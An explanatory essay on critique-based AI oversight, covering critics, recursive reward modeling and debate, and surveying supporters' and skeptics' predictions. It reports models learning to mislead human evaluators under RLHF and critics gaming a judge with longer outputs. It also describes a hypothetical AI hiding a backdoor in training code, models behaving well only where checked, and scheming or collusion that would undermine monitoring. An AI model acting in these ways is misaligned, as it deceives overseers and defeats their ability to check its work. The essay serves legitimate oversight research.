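# Critique-based oversight of AI: what supporters and skeptics predict, and which results would change their minds

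## How AI critics are meant to help people judge AI work

Critique-based oversight, or AI-assisted evaluation, means judging an AI system's work with the help of another AI system that points out flaws in that work. It is meant to let people judge work they could not judge alone, such as a very long program or a technical argument outside their field. It is one branch of scalable oversight. Jan Leike, then co-head of an alignment team at OpenAI, described that field to Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) as a collection of techniques for using AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks.

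In critique-based oversight, the policy is the model whose work is being judged, the critic is the model that looks for flaws in that work, and the judge is the person or model that gives the verdict. Supporters expect this arrangement to keep pace with improving models for long enough to matter, while skeptics expect it to fail, often without anyone noticing. Many researchers hold parts of both positions.

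### How a verdict becomes a reward

Developers train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, and people rate or rank them. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model, which stands in for the human raters and can score far more answers than they could read. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a division of labor in which people teach the system what to achieve and the system works out how. Raters only need to recognize a good result, which is usually easier than producing one.

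Nothing in the procedure checks whether an answer is right, though. The reward depends on the raters' verdict, so if raters tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, training will produce more of it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models to sound truthful, whether or not they are. The same thing can happen without a human in the loop. Leike and colleagues reprinted a result from an Atari game in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The score the reward model gave the agent kept rising while the agent's actual score in the game collapsed.

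Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They gave subjects between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems were correct. After RLHF the model was no better at either task, but the subjects wrongly approved its answers more often, with the false positive rate rising by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. People with more time might have done better, but more time only helps up to a point. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagined a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Nobody can reliably say whether such code is safe to run, however long they study it.

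The capability gap is how much better the policy is than the judge at the task.

### One judgment with a critic's help

Suppose an AI model writes a 4,000-line file-sharing service. One function should open only files inside a directory called /safedir, and it enforces this by checking whether the requested path starts with "/safedir". A reviewer reading from the top could easily pass over that line because it looks like the check the customer asked for.

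The critic reads the customer's request and the program, then comments on that line that the check is insecure because a user could get around it with a similarly named directory. This leaves the reviewer with a much easier question, which is whether "/safedir_private/passwords.txt" starts with "/safedir". It does, so the function would open a file it should refuse. The reviewer gives the program a low mark, which feeds into the reward, and training makes the policy a little less likely to write such checks.

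The four thousand lines are invented, but the bug and the comment are real. They come from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which describes CriticGPT, a critic trained at OpenAI using human feedback. People who can't find the bugs in a program would have trouble telling a good critique from a bad one, so the researchers had contractors insert subtle errors into model-written code, record what they had done, and check that an existing critic missed each error at least some of the time. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program. Since they knew where at least one bug was, they could see which critiques had caught it.

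The reviewer in the example still depends heavily on the critic. A critic can report a bug that isn't there, which wastes time and may persuade someone to reject sound work. It can also miss a bug, which is harder to notice because the reviewer looked closely at only one of the four thousand lines and has to trust that the critic searched the rest properly. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that complex real-world bugs can spread across many lines and be hard to pin down or explain, but they did not study such bugs, and the programs in their tests were mostly short.

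### Recursive reward modeling

Planting bugs works as long as people can write and understand the bugs that matter. For harder work, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling. People first use ordinary feedback to train an assistant on a task they can judge unaided. The assistant then helps them judge a harder task, and they use these assisted judgments to train the next model, which can help with a still harder task. The assistance may be a critique, a summary of a large body of data, an interpretation of the new model's internals, or the solution to a sub-problem the person has split off.

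With programs, two levels look like this:

1. People train a bug-finder. It reads a short program and reports a bug, together with an input that triggers it. A person runs the program on that input, sees whether it misbehaves, and rewards the bug-finder accordingly.
2. People train a program-writer. They cannot review its four-thousand-line programs themselves, but they can confirm or dismiss each bug that the bug-finder reports. Those verdicts become the program-writer's reward.

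A third level becomes necessary when the bug-finder's reports get too complicated to check. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) gave the example of a bug that only an elaborate test case can demonstrate. The person then needs another assistant to look for mistakes in the test case. In one of the original proposal's examples outside programming, a person judging a model's fantasy novel could use assistants to summarize the plot, track the development of the characters and check the grammar, tasks that are all simpler than writing the novel.

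Leike and colleagues compared critique to formulas in logic. In ordinary reward modeling, the policy looks for an output x that the person approves, written ∃x φ(x), meaning that there exists an x that passes the check φ. With a critic, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), and the policy has to find an x that the person still approves after every possible objection y. Each further level adds another "there exists" or "for all", and so reaches problems that are harder in a precise sense. The analogy assumes that the critic finds a damaging objection whenever one exists. An actual critic searches a limited number of objections and may not recognize a damaging one when it comes across it.

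The ladder also requires each assistant's job to be simpler and narrower than that of the model it helps to judge. Together, the assistants must cover everything that matters about the work, because nothing constrains the new model on aspects that nobody assesses. Errors must also not accumulate from one level to the next, and Leike and colleagues listed whether this can be achieved as an important open question. If errors stay bounded, one can argue for the safety of the whole ladder step by step, as in a proof by induction. If they grow, a small flaw in the bug-finder becomes a larger one in everything built on it.

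In his talk, Leike also raised the problem of knowing when to trust the assistant. A model might be better than its trainers at identifying which tasks they can check, and behave well only on those. He thought the second level alone would get people very far. A year later, McAleese and colleagues, including Leike, still described critique as only the first step of recursive reward modeling, and wrote that they did not know whether it could support the later steps.

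### Debate and consultancy

In debate, the critic is an opposing model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two models answer the same question, then take turns making short statements until a judge picks the winner. For example, when asked where to go on vacation, one model says Alaska and the other says Bali. The Alaska model objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali model replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point where the argument stops, rather than compare the destinations in every respect. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and was meant as a training method, in which models would play many such games and learn from the verdicts. A policy's answer followed by a critic's objection is a very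 short debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in this format in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*: if a share r of the judge's votes went to the policy, the critic received a reward of 1 − r.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge may question it, but nobody argues the other side. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, and assigned their consultants the wrong answer half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) points out that this makes it an easy baseline to beat. The paper therefore also measures how judges do with no help, and tests an "open" consultancy in which the model chooses its side. A finding that debate beats consultancy means much less than a finding that debate beats the judge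 working alone, and reports of experiments don't always make clear which they found.

### What experiments can measure

To check whether a judge was right, experimenters need to know the correct answer, or ground truth, which the judge does not know. They also need a capability gap between the judge and the debaters, which they commonly create either by withholding information, such as a story that only the debaters can read, or by using a weaker model as the judge. A judge who lacks only the story can catch up once an honest debater quotes the right passage, but a less skilled judge may have all the evidence and still not follow the argument. The less skilled judge's situation seems closer to that of people overseeing models much more able than themselves.

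Ground truth is easiest to get on crisp tasks, which have clear success criteria, such as a mathematical proof or code that must pass tests. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and competent people may disagree about them. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes fuzzy tasks that are easy to supervise from those that are hard to supervise. Recognizing a bus in a photograph is easy to supervise, because people can tell whether one is there even though nobody can define exactly what a bus looks like. On hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, human judgment is systematically wrong, not merely divided. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Polling more of those physicists would not have fixed the mistake. Crisp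 tasks can also be hard to judge, since a person may be unable to check a long proof even though it is definitely either valid or not.

Judge hacking, a form of reward hacking, is winning the judge's approval by means other than being right. When ground truth is available, researchers can recognize it because the reward keeps rising while the share of correct answers falls. Both policies and critics can do it. In early runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the critic won almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques, which the judge favored, so the researchers had to impose a word limit.

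Critiques can also fail without any manipulation. A model may be able to tell that a piece of work is flawed without being able to point to the flaw, which leaves the judge with nothing to check. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tries to measure this difference, called the discriminator-critique gap, by comparing two ways of choosing between two answers that a model wrote to the same question. The first uses the model's own estimate of whether each answer is flawed. In the second, the model writes a critique of each answer, a person rates how serious the valid objections are, and the answer with the milder objections is chosen. If the model's estimates pick out better answers than its critiques do, the gap is positive, which suggests that the model has relevant knowledge it isn't putting into words.

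Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap on text summaries, and it stayed about the same size as models grew. The gap was negative on six-digit addition, where critiques did better. Part of a positive gap may have little to do with hidden understanding. Saunders and colleagues noted that a model might recognize a careless writer's style and mark the work down without spotting any particular error.

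One more number turns up often. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between a weak supervisor's score and the fully supervised score that a method closes. Burns and colleagues introduced it for strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels. Say the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right, a strong model trained on the correct answers gets 80%, and the same strong model trained with the method under test gets 75%. Then

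PGR = (method − weak) / (fully supervised − weak) = (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75

A PGR of 0 means the method closed none of the distance, and 1 means it closed all of it. The ratio doesn't show how large the distance was, however. Going from 79% to 79.75% when the ceiling is 80% also gives 0.75. Studies also differ in their starting point. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues measured from the best score of a policy trained without a critic, not from the judge's own score. Computing a PGR requires the correct answers, so it is hardest to obtain on the tasks where people would most want critics.

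### When a prediction can settle something

A useful prediction about AI critics names a measurement, a condition and a direction, and the other side has to expect something different. "AI critics will help people find bugs" is a poor test of the dispute because most skeptics would agree with it. A better test would compare a judge's accuracy with and without a critic as the AI being judged becomes steadily more able, while the judge stays the same and the AI is trained against that judge's verdicts throughout. An experiment like this can decide between someone who expects the difference in accuracy to hold up and someone who expects it to shrink toward zero. If either leaves out the training, or doesn't say how wide the capability gap should be, both can claim the same result as support. These predictions are far easier to test on tasks with clear correct answers than on fuzzy ones, where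 the two sides would first have to agree on which verdicts were correct.

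## What supporters expect as models improve, and why

Jan Leike has made the fullest case for critique-based oversight. He published it in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) while at OpenAI, and updated it in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) while at Anthropic. Both essays concern alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, because Leike most wants to hand that work over to AI.

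Leike argues that in most domains, evaluating work is easier than producing it. A person with an AI assistant therefore has an advantage over a model about as capable as the assistant, because they only have to judge the work that the model has to produce. That advantage should let recursive reward modeling progress from one level to the next. Leike doesn't expect the method to scale indefinitely. He writes that it "just needs to scale far enough" for people to supervise a lot of alignment research, and that AI systems can then help to align their successors.

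Supporters expect an AI assistant to help people check work they couldn't review alone. Suppose a model can write 1,000-line programs without serious mistakes and find the mistakes in 3,000-line programs. If its developers train it to write 2,000-line programs, a copy of it can still catch the mistakes. If the next model reliably writes 5,000 lines and checks 15,000, it can still check longer programs than it can reliably write, even if no person could review either length unaided. This margin disappears if writing improves faster than checking, and it doesn't help if the copy leaves mistakes out of its report or the person can't confirm the ones it reports.

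In his 2023 talk, Leike said this margin would let people with one level of assistance obtain all the alignment research that has no flaws they could confirm once someone pointed them out. Such research could still have flaws they could not confirm. Leike also thought it very plausible that some tasks are out of reach with any number of levels of assistance, but he hoped that the research people could obtain would yield techniques for aligning models on those tasks.

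### Is evaluation really easier?

Computer science has the clearest examples of problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. In the satisfiability problem, the task is to find true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every such formula, but anyone can check a proposed set of values by substituting them. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of problems has this property, which is roughly the conjecture P ≠ NP. A set of values that works proves that a formula has a solution, but nobody knows how to give an equally short proof for every formula that has none. Similarly, one bug and the input that triggers it prove that a program is flawed, but nothing so short proves that no bugs remain.

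Leike uses everyday examples to argue that evaluating something is easier than producing it. Soccer fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, buyers can compare smartphones they could never build, and employers can assess work in far less time than it takes to do. These examples are reasonable, but spectator sports are a selected sample, since few people would watch a contest they couldn't follow. The judges also see results, because fans have a scoreboard, buyers can use the phone, and employers find out whether the product sells. Leike's own counterexample is nutritional supplements, which buyers can't assess without expensive lab equipment, and poor products often fill that market. He left open how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world.

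Academic research is the example closest to the intended use. In a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, two committees independently reviewed the same papers. Leike estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review (four reviews of three hours each). Yet the committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper and, he wrote, 94% of the time on accepting papers rated for an oral or spotlight presentation, the conference's highest grades. He called this "an incredibly high agreement rate".

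The 77% is correct. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, the program chairs' own report, counted 203 disagreements among 882 papers, or 23.0%. However, the committees accepted only 22.7% of the papers on average, and two committees that reject most papers will often agree even if they decide at random. At that acceptance rate, the agreement expected by chance is

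0.227² + 0.773² = 0.649, or 64.9%

The real committees covered about a third of the distance between chance and perfect agreement:

(77.0 − 64.9) / (100 − 64.9) = 0.34

The committees agreed mostly on rejections. The chairs' totals imply that both committees accepted 99 papers and neither accepted 580, including 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without the withdrawn papers, agreement falls to 73%, which is 31% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. One committee's decision still helped predict the other's. A paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first committee turned down.

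The 94% is more misleading. It appears to describe how often the two sets of committees would agree if the conference accepted only orals and spotlights, not how often a paper that impressed one committee got past the other. The second set rejected 13 of the 25 papers that the first recommended as spotlights, and the first rejected 13 of the second's 23. If only orals and spotlights were accepted, the two sets would have accepted 29 and 25 papers, with three in common. Since each would be rejecting about 97% of papers, choosing at random would also produce 94% agreement. Beygelzimer and colleagues put the improvement over chance at that threshold at only 3%.

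Leike also compared the 77% favorably with the 70–80% agreement among OpenAI's labelers. If those labelers were choosing between two answers, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so their actual agreement was 40–60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, further than the NeurIPS committees got.

Reviewers still learn something about a paper for roughly 1% of the effort of writing it. Leike's conclusion was also fairly modest, that evaluation is easier at least for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. But the committees decide what gets in, so at that task they can be inconsistent but not wrong. They can be wrong about whether a proof is valid, and some of the disagreements arose because one committee found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. If both missed such an error, that counts as agreement in the experiment.

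### Leike's own exceptions

Leike listed several exceptions to the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. It's easier to write your signature than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

Work designed to fool the evaluator can also be much harder to judge than ordinary work. Go programs that beat the best human players still lose to simple exploits. In Leike's hypothetical example from alignment research, an AI writes code for training another model and hides a backdoor in that model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible would approve the code.

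Another exception is code that reviewers can't safely run because it might break out of the restricted environment meant to contain it. Leike thought rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. He cited Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can determine a program's behavior from its text.

Adversarial work and code too risky to run resemble the oversight of a very capable model much more than soccer or smartphones do. Wen and colleagues showed that RLHF can lead to deception that nobody intended. Supporters reply that the critic has the same knowledge as the policy. Leike told Filan that if one copy of a model hid malicious code in a program, another copy would presumably know that such code could be there, and a small discriminator-critique gap would give some confidence that it would report it. This requires a critic that is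 about as capable as the policy and has been trained to look for flaws.

Leike also addressed the obfuscated-arguments objection, which is that a false argument can be too complicated for anyone to find its flaw. He replied that people can reject work that comes without adequate evidence.

He also argued that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who found a solution could not convince anyone else of it, and every AI developer would have to rediscover it alone. That would be bad news for human researchers, but it doesn't show that evaluation is easier. Human researchers also have years to test and debate an idea, and an automated lab might produce ideas much faster than people could test or debate them.

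### A limited goal

Leike thinks people need to build an automated alignment researcher that makes progress faster than they can, rather than work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than humans. In 2022 he called such a system a minimal viable product. This goal is less demanding in several ways. The system could do without internet access, persistent memory or long-term goals of its own. It would not have to report every flaw it knows about in a proposal, provided people had some other way to find them. It could also be slow or expensive to run, because it would not be competing with other products. But its results would shape the next generation of AI, which would give it a way to gain power, so Leike wanted people to scrutinize those results especially closely.

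Filan pressed Leike on whether small, well-defined tasks could add up to research, since deciding what to do next seems to require seeing the whole picture. Leike replied that the model only has to propose a next step, and that a person can reward it if the direction looks better than any they could have thought of. That judgment is fuzzy, and a mistake in choosing a direction is serious. In his 2022 essay, Leike wrote that choosing research problems was probably the task he would least like to entrust to models whose alignment was in doubt. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, takes up Leike's goal and suggests automating empirical research first, then using it to help make conceptual research safe to automate.

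In the same 2023 interview, Leike said that OpenAI aimed to solve superintelligence alignment by mid-2027. He gave an 85% chance that some version of the plan would eventually work, up from about 60% a year earlier. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that stood at 15%, but Leike pointed out that it was about success within four years.

The 2026 update is more optimistic about alignment in general and relies less on AI critics. Leike reported that models from several companies had become better behaved over 2025, as measured by automated audits in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third grades the result. He cautioned that this was still "easy mode", since people could read and understand what the models produced. The goal was now to build a model that was as good at alignment research as Leike and his colleagues, and that they trusted more than themselves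 to do it well. He argued that they would be able to follow its work because alignment research is their own field.

In 2022 he said that recursive reward modeling won't work well on tasks that are no easier to evaluate than to do, so it mattered that alignment research was easier to evaluate. By 2026 he reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks but said the plan might not need it. Researchers can already measure progress on several alignment problems, for instance with the performance gap recovered. For the rest, automated researchers could try many ideas, keep the interesting findings and replicate them repeatedly. If that also failed, people would do the parts that need taste while AI did the engineering. These fallbacks make the plan more likely to succeed but also harder to refute, because critic models could fail on fuzzy tasks without the plan failing.

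Evidence already exists for the measurable part. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the results were scored on public benchmarks, so nobody had to judge the research itself, and Chen and colleagues distinguish this work from hard-to-supervise problems such as scalable oversight.

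Even Leike's own statements don't make clear how much of alignment research is like this. In January 2026 he wrote that decisions based on taste took up only a very small fraction of his team's time. In an April post on X, Leike (2026) wrote that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and requires taste to evaluate. Both can be true if researchers spend most of their hours on engineering and a few on the judgments that give it value. Automating the engineering would then leave the hardest evaluation problem unsolved.

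Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models have arguably already passed the level at which people can supervise them reliably. He thinks alignment has kept improving anyway because models show little sign of scheming or colluding, so they can monitor one another. But he doesn't think models are aligned well enough yet to take over alignment research, and he expects progress to take many rounds of experiments, with AI helping.

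### Why better debaters should give better verdicts

Debate gives supporters another reason to expect oversight to improve along with the models. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, propose it specifically for superhuman systems. The two debaters are typically copies of the same model, so training that makes one better at making misleading arguments also makes the other better at refuting them. If lies are harder to tell than to refute, as Irving and colleagues supposed, each gain in skill should help the honest side more. Even a judge who never improves should then reach more accurate verdicts as the debaters get stronger. The same reasoning doesn't apply to consultancy, because a more skilled consultant is more persuasive even when it is wrong.

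However, the truth's advantage comes entirely from the assumption about lies, not from equal skill, and supporters of debate attach conditions to it. The summary of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists three things debate needs to reward the right behavior: guarantees that training explores enough of the possible strategies, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Even then, it claims sufficient safety only in low-stakes settings, where no single error is a disaster, and only if training continues while the system is in use.

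Geoffrey Irving, lead author on the original proposal, is cautious. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that no oversight method now in use definitely works at scale. People can argue for hours, he said, but exchanges between models lose accuracy and break down after a few turns. If so, we can learn little about long debates between superhuman models from the results of today's short ones, good or bad. Still, Irving is not a pessimist. In August 2026 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent skeptic, who said that aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of current human institutions. Irving signaled strong disagreement, according to the transcript by gustaf (2026).

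It is also uncertain how much of debate's benefit comes from having an opponent. Pfau, in *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, reported that a debate-like way of combining judgments beat majority voting by about 20 percentage points, but that extra critiques and rebuttals helped mainly because averaging over them made the scores less noisy. Selecting the most damaging critique made little difference, except in one programming setting that also allowed rebuttals. Averaging doesn't give the honest side an advantage that grows with skill.

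### The predictions

Supporters rarely specify both how to measure a prediction and what range of model capability it covers, so some of the tests below are inferred from their arguments. None of the seven predictions has a firm date.

1. People with a critic judge work more accurately than the same people without one. The measure is the share of planted flaws they catch in a given time, on work at or somewhat above the level they can judge alone. Leike proposed this kind of test in 2022 and attached no condition to the prediction. Many skeptics would agree with it.

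2. The critic's help remains useful as models improve, at least until they do alignment research as well as people. To test this, researchers would measure the gain in accuracy across a series of stronger and stronger policies, keeping the judges the same and matching each policy with an equally capable critic. The prediction is conditional on evaluation staying easier than generation for the tasks in question. A failure far above human level would not count against it. The 2026 version is narrower, because Leike's plan can now survive a failure on hard fuzzy tasks.

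3. Models report most of the flaws they can detect. The measure is the discriminator-critique gap, on tasks where people miss the flaws, for every model up to the human-level researcher. In 2022, Leike called the gap surprisingly small but worried that it wasn't shrinking as models grew. He allowed for some gap if people could find the remaining flaws in another way. His 2026 list of ways to measure progress leaves this one out.

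4. Debate leads to more accurate verdicts as the debaters get stronger and the judge stays the same. The comparison should be with the judge working alone, after the debaters have trained to win. If Irving is right, the range that matters begins with models that can sustain a long argument, and it extends to superhuman ones. The prediction depends on the conditions that Buhl and colleagues set, including a solution to obfuscated arguments.

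5. Experts can follow what a human-level automated alignment researcher is doing. Researchers could test this by planting errors in AI-run projects and counting how many specialists find. The claim is more prominent in 2026 than it was in 2022, and broader in one respect, since it relies on experts understanding the work directly and not only on their judging it with a critic's help. It stops at human level, and Leike doesn't extend it to superintelligence.

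6. AI does nearly all the work of alignment research. In 2023 Leike told Filan he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. The measure is the share of tasks that AI completes, together with how well its methods hold up on tests it hasn't seen. Mid-2027 was OpenAI's target for the larger goal of aligning superintelligence, and the 2026 update says only that the automated researcher is "in sight". That version is also narrower, since it would count automating the engineering alone as a large gain.

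7. Alignment keeps improving beyond the point where people can supervise reliably, because models monitor other models. This is Barak's claim, and he thinks that the range in question has already begun. The measure is how often each new generation breaks its rules, lies or hacks its rewards. The prediction holds only while models don't scheme or collude, and Barak warns that if they start to, it will be hard even to measure their alignment.

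## What skeptics expect as models improve, and why

Most skeptics accept that AI critics are useful today but expect that usefulness to run out as models improve, for reasons that differ among them. Some think an honest critic can know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to show where. Others think people are bad at checking most things, with or without help, and won't notice the failures that matter until too late. Another group, which includes several designers of debate protocols, worries that every paper in a body of research could hold up and the overall conclusion still be wrong. The mildest skeptics expect the methods to work up to about human level and not far beyond it. Few in any of these groups name a measurement or a date, so most of the tests listed below with their predictions are inferred from their arguments.

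### Flaws that a critic can't locate

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which an honest debater can tell that an argument is false but can't find the step that fails. Leike summarizes it in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* with an example about prime numbers.

A computer can often tell that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If an odd number N is prime, then 2ᴺ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 91, 2⁹⁰ leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 isn't prime, but you can't tell from the 64 that its factors are 7 and 13. Anyone can find those by trial. For the product of two enormous primes, a computer can still run the test, but nobody knows how to find the factors in a reasonable time.

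Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a product N is prime because nothing between 2 and the square root of N divides it. The judge can't check that many numbers, so the debater splits the range in half and says that neither half contains a divisor. The honest debater has run the test and knows that one of those statements is false, but has to guess which half to challenge. The dishonest debater then splits that half in two, and they continue until the range is short enough for the judge to check. After ten splits, the honest debater has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having chosen the half with the divisor every time, and a very long number needs far more than ten splits. The judge therefore almost always checks a range that contains no divisor and sides with the dishonest debater.

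Neither the honest debater nor the dishonest one knows where the divisor is. The false claim wins even though the debaters are equally able, which contradicts the assumption that lies are harder to tell than to refute. The judge can't fix this by rejecting every long argument, because many valid arguments are also long.

Leike replied that recursive reward modeling could handle this case. An assistant can explain how the test works, and people can accept its result as sufficient evidence without seeing a divisor. He thought the harder cases were those in which a model has a reliable intuition that it can't explain or support. For example, a model might predict biological processes very well but be unable to describe them in terms people understand. If it designed a drug, an equally capable assistant couldn't tell people whether the drug was safe, and human trials might miss side effects that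 take many years to appear.

Leike would reject work that relies on a model's unexplained intuition. If a program depends on a model's sense that some number is prime, the critic points out that the evidence is missing, and people reject the program. This protects them if the model is trying to sneak in a bug, but it also means they lose correct work and have to use something less efficient or do the task themselves. Leike argued that automated alignment research could tolerate large losses of this kind. He also expected the problem to show up as a discriminator-critique gap if it was widespread, and in 2022 his team had not managed to produce a clean example.

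The rule works best when the missing evidence is obvious. An obfuscated argument has plenty of evidence, in the form of many plausible steps, and the judge has to recognize that it isn't enough. Leike has never found this problem as discouraging as others do. In a forum comment collected in *All of janleike's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that he didn't really understand why it had changed so many people's minds.

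Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a theoretical answer called prover-estimator debate in 2025. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability but doesn't have to say which is false. The prover must then pick one and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

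Suppose the prover in the prime-number example divides the range into 1,024 parts. The estimator can determine that one part contains the divisor but not which one, so it gives each part a 1 in 1,024 chance. Together, these estimates imply that N isn't prime. To win, the prover has to show that the estimate for a particular part is wrong. It can't do so reliably because it can't locate the divisor either, so this limitation now hurts the dishonest side as much as the honest one.

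The guarantee holds only for claims with a stable argument, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. The argument from ranges is extremely unstable, since raising each part's chance from zero to 1 in 1,024 changes the conclusion from prime to not prime. Even for a number that really is prime, a prover would need a better argument, and mathematicians do know short proofs that a number is prime. But a true claim with only unstable arguments would lose, so the protocol has a drawback much like the one Leike accepts. Nobody knows how many of the important claims in alignment research have stable arguments. The result is also a theorem about idealized debaters, and experiments with reinforcement learning are needed to show whether training produces anything like them.

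These skeptics would expect the following:

1. When a claim is false but nobody can locate the flaw, judges become less accurate as the argument for it gets longer, even with a critic as able as the policy. Researchers could measure accuracy against argument length, using models trained to win. The prediction applies once models can construct long arguments. In 2023 Christiano saw little sign that the problem would matter in practice for modestly superhuman systems.

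2. The discriminator-critique gap grows on harder tasks, because models come to detect flaws that they can't put into words. Leike agreed that the gap is the right thing to measure. The prediction has no date, but it should come true first in fields where models learn from large amounts of data that people don't understand well.

### Whether checking is easier at all

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, rejects the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. He thinks people take it from computer science without noticing how the examples were picked. The P ≠ NP conjecture concerns only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it doesn't imply that checking is easier than solving in general. For other problems, checking can be harder than generating. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, but no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program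 will.

Christiano answered that a customer who wants a program that halts can send back any program for which this isn't obvious. Similarly, he argued that it is very hard to tell whether a large program has a vulnerability but usually easy to confirm a correct report of one, which is what people would have to do with AI critics. He asked for a counterexample, a real vulnerability that stays hard to confirm after someone has pointed it out. He had looked at entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking malicious code and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

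Wentworth replied that nobody should expect to notice such counterexamples, since a flaw that is hard to confirm is also hard to recognize as a counterexample. He pointed to jury trials, where one lawyer can expose a hole in the other's case and the jury may still not see it. Christiano thought people could look for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take an hour to confirm, or ten, or a hundred. Looking for these cases seems more useful, because if no report of a software vulnerability takes even ten hours to confirm, it would be surprising if many took a thousand. With software, someone can also settle the matter by carrying out the attack, but alignment research often has no equivalent.

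Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, traces most of his disagreement with Christiano to this one belief. He expects that if he researched his keyboard, refrigerator, flip-flops or other household items in depth, he would usually find them worse than he had realized, in ways he would have paid to fix. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have no reason to fix these flaws. He expects AI-written alignment research to be bad in the same way, because the people who commission it don't know what to pay attention to. He puts "approximately-zero probability" on Christiano being basically right about checking, though he still sees a significant chance of successfully delegating most alignment work.

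One objection in the discussion was that supporters need checking only to be easier than producing, even if it is still hard. A refrigerator with hidden defects doesn't count against them unless building a better one would be easier than finding the defects. Wentworth's household examples don't answer this objection, but his narrower claim in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* does. He wrote that a single property is enough to block delegation if people need it to survive and can't easily verify it. In that case, the plan would fail even if most of the AI system's properties were easy to check.

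A commenter in a debate about Leike's plan tried to put numbers on how much appearances can mislead. Suppose that among all texts of a certain length, 2²⁰⁰ would strike a reviewer as promising alignment proposals, and 2¹⁰⁰ of these are correct. A random promising proposal is then correct with probability

2¹⁰⁰ / 2²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰

Training an AI to look promising can't close the gap between looking promising and being right, so something else has to make it tend to be right. Longer reviews would rule out many wrong proposals, but the commenter guessed that an enormous number would survive even years of study by one of the field's best researchers.

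Christiano objected that the same count applies to people. Wrong proposals also vastly outnumber right ones among the texts a person could write, yet more than a tiny fraction of human research is worthwhile. Wentworth answered that people can inspect and trust the thinking that led to their own proposals, while an AI might give a readable account that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Christiano agreed that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing honest work when reviews are short, but he thought honest work quickly becomes easier once reviews are long and include critics as well informed as the author. The numbers were invented, so the count mostly shows that approval alone can't make an AI reliable.

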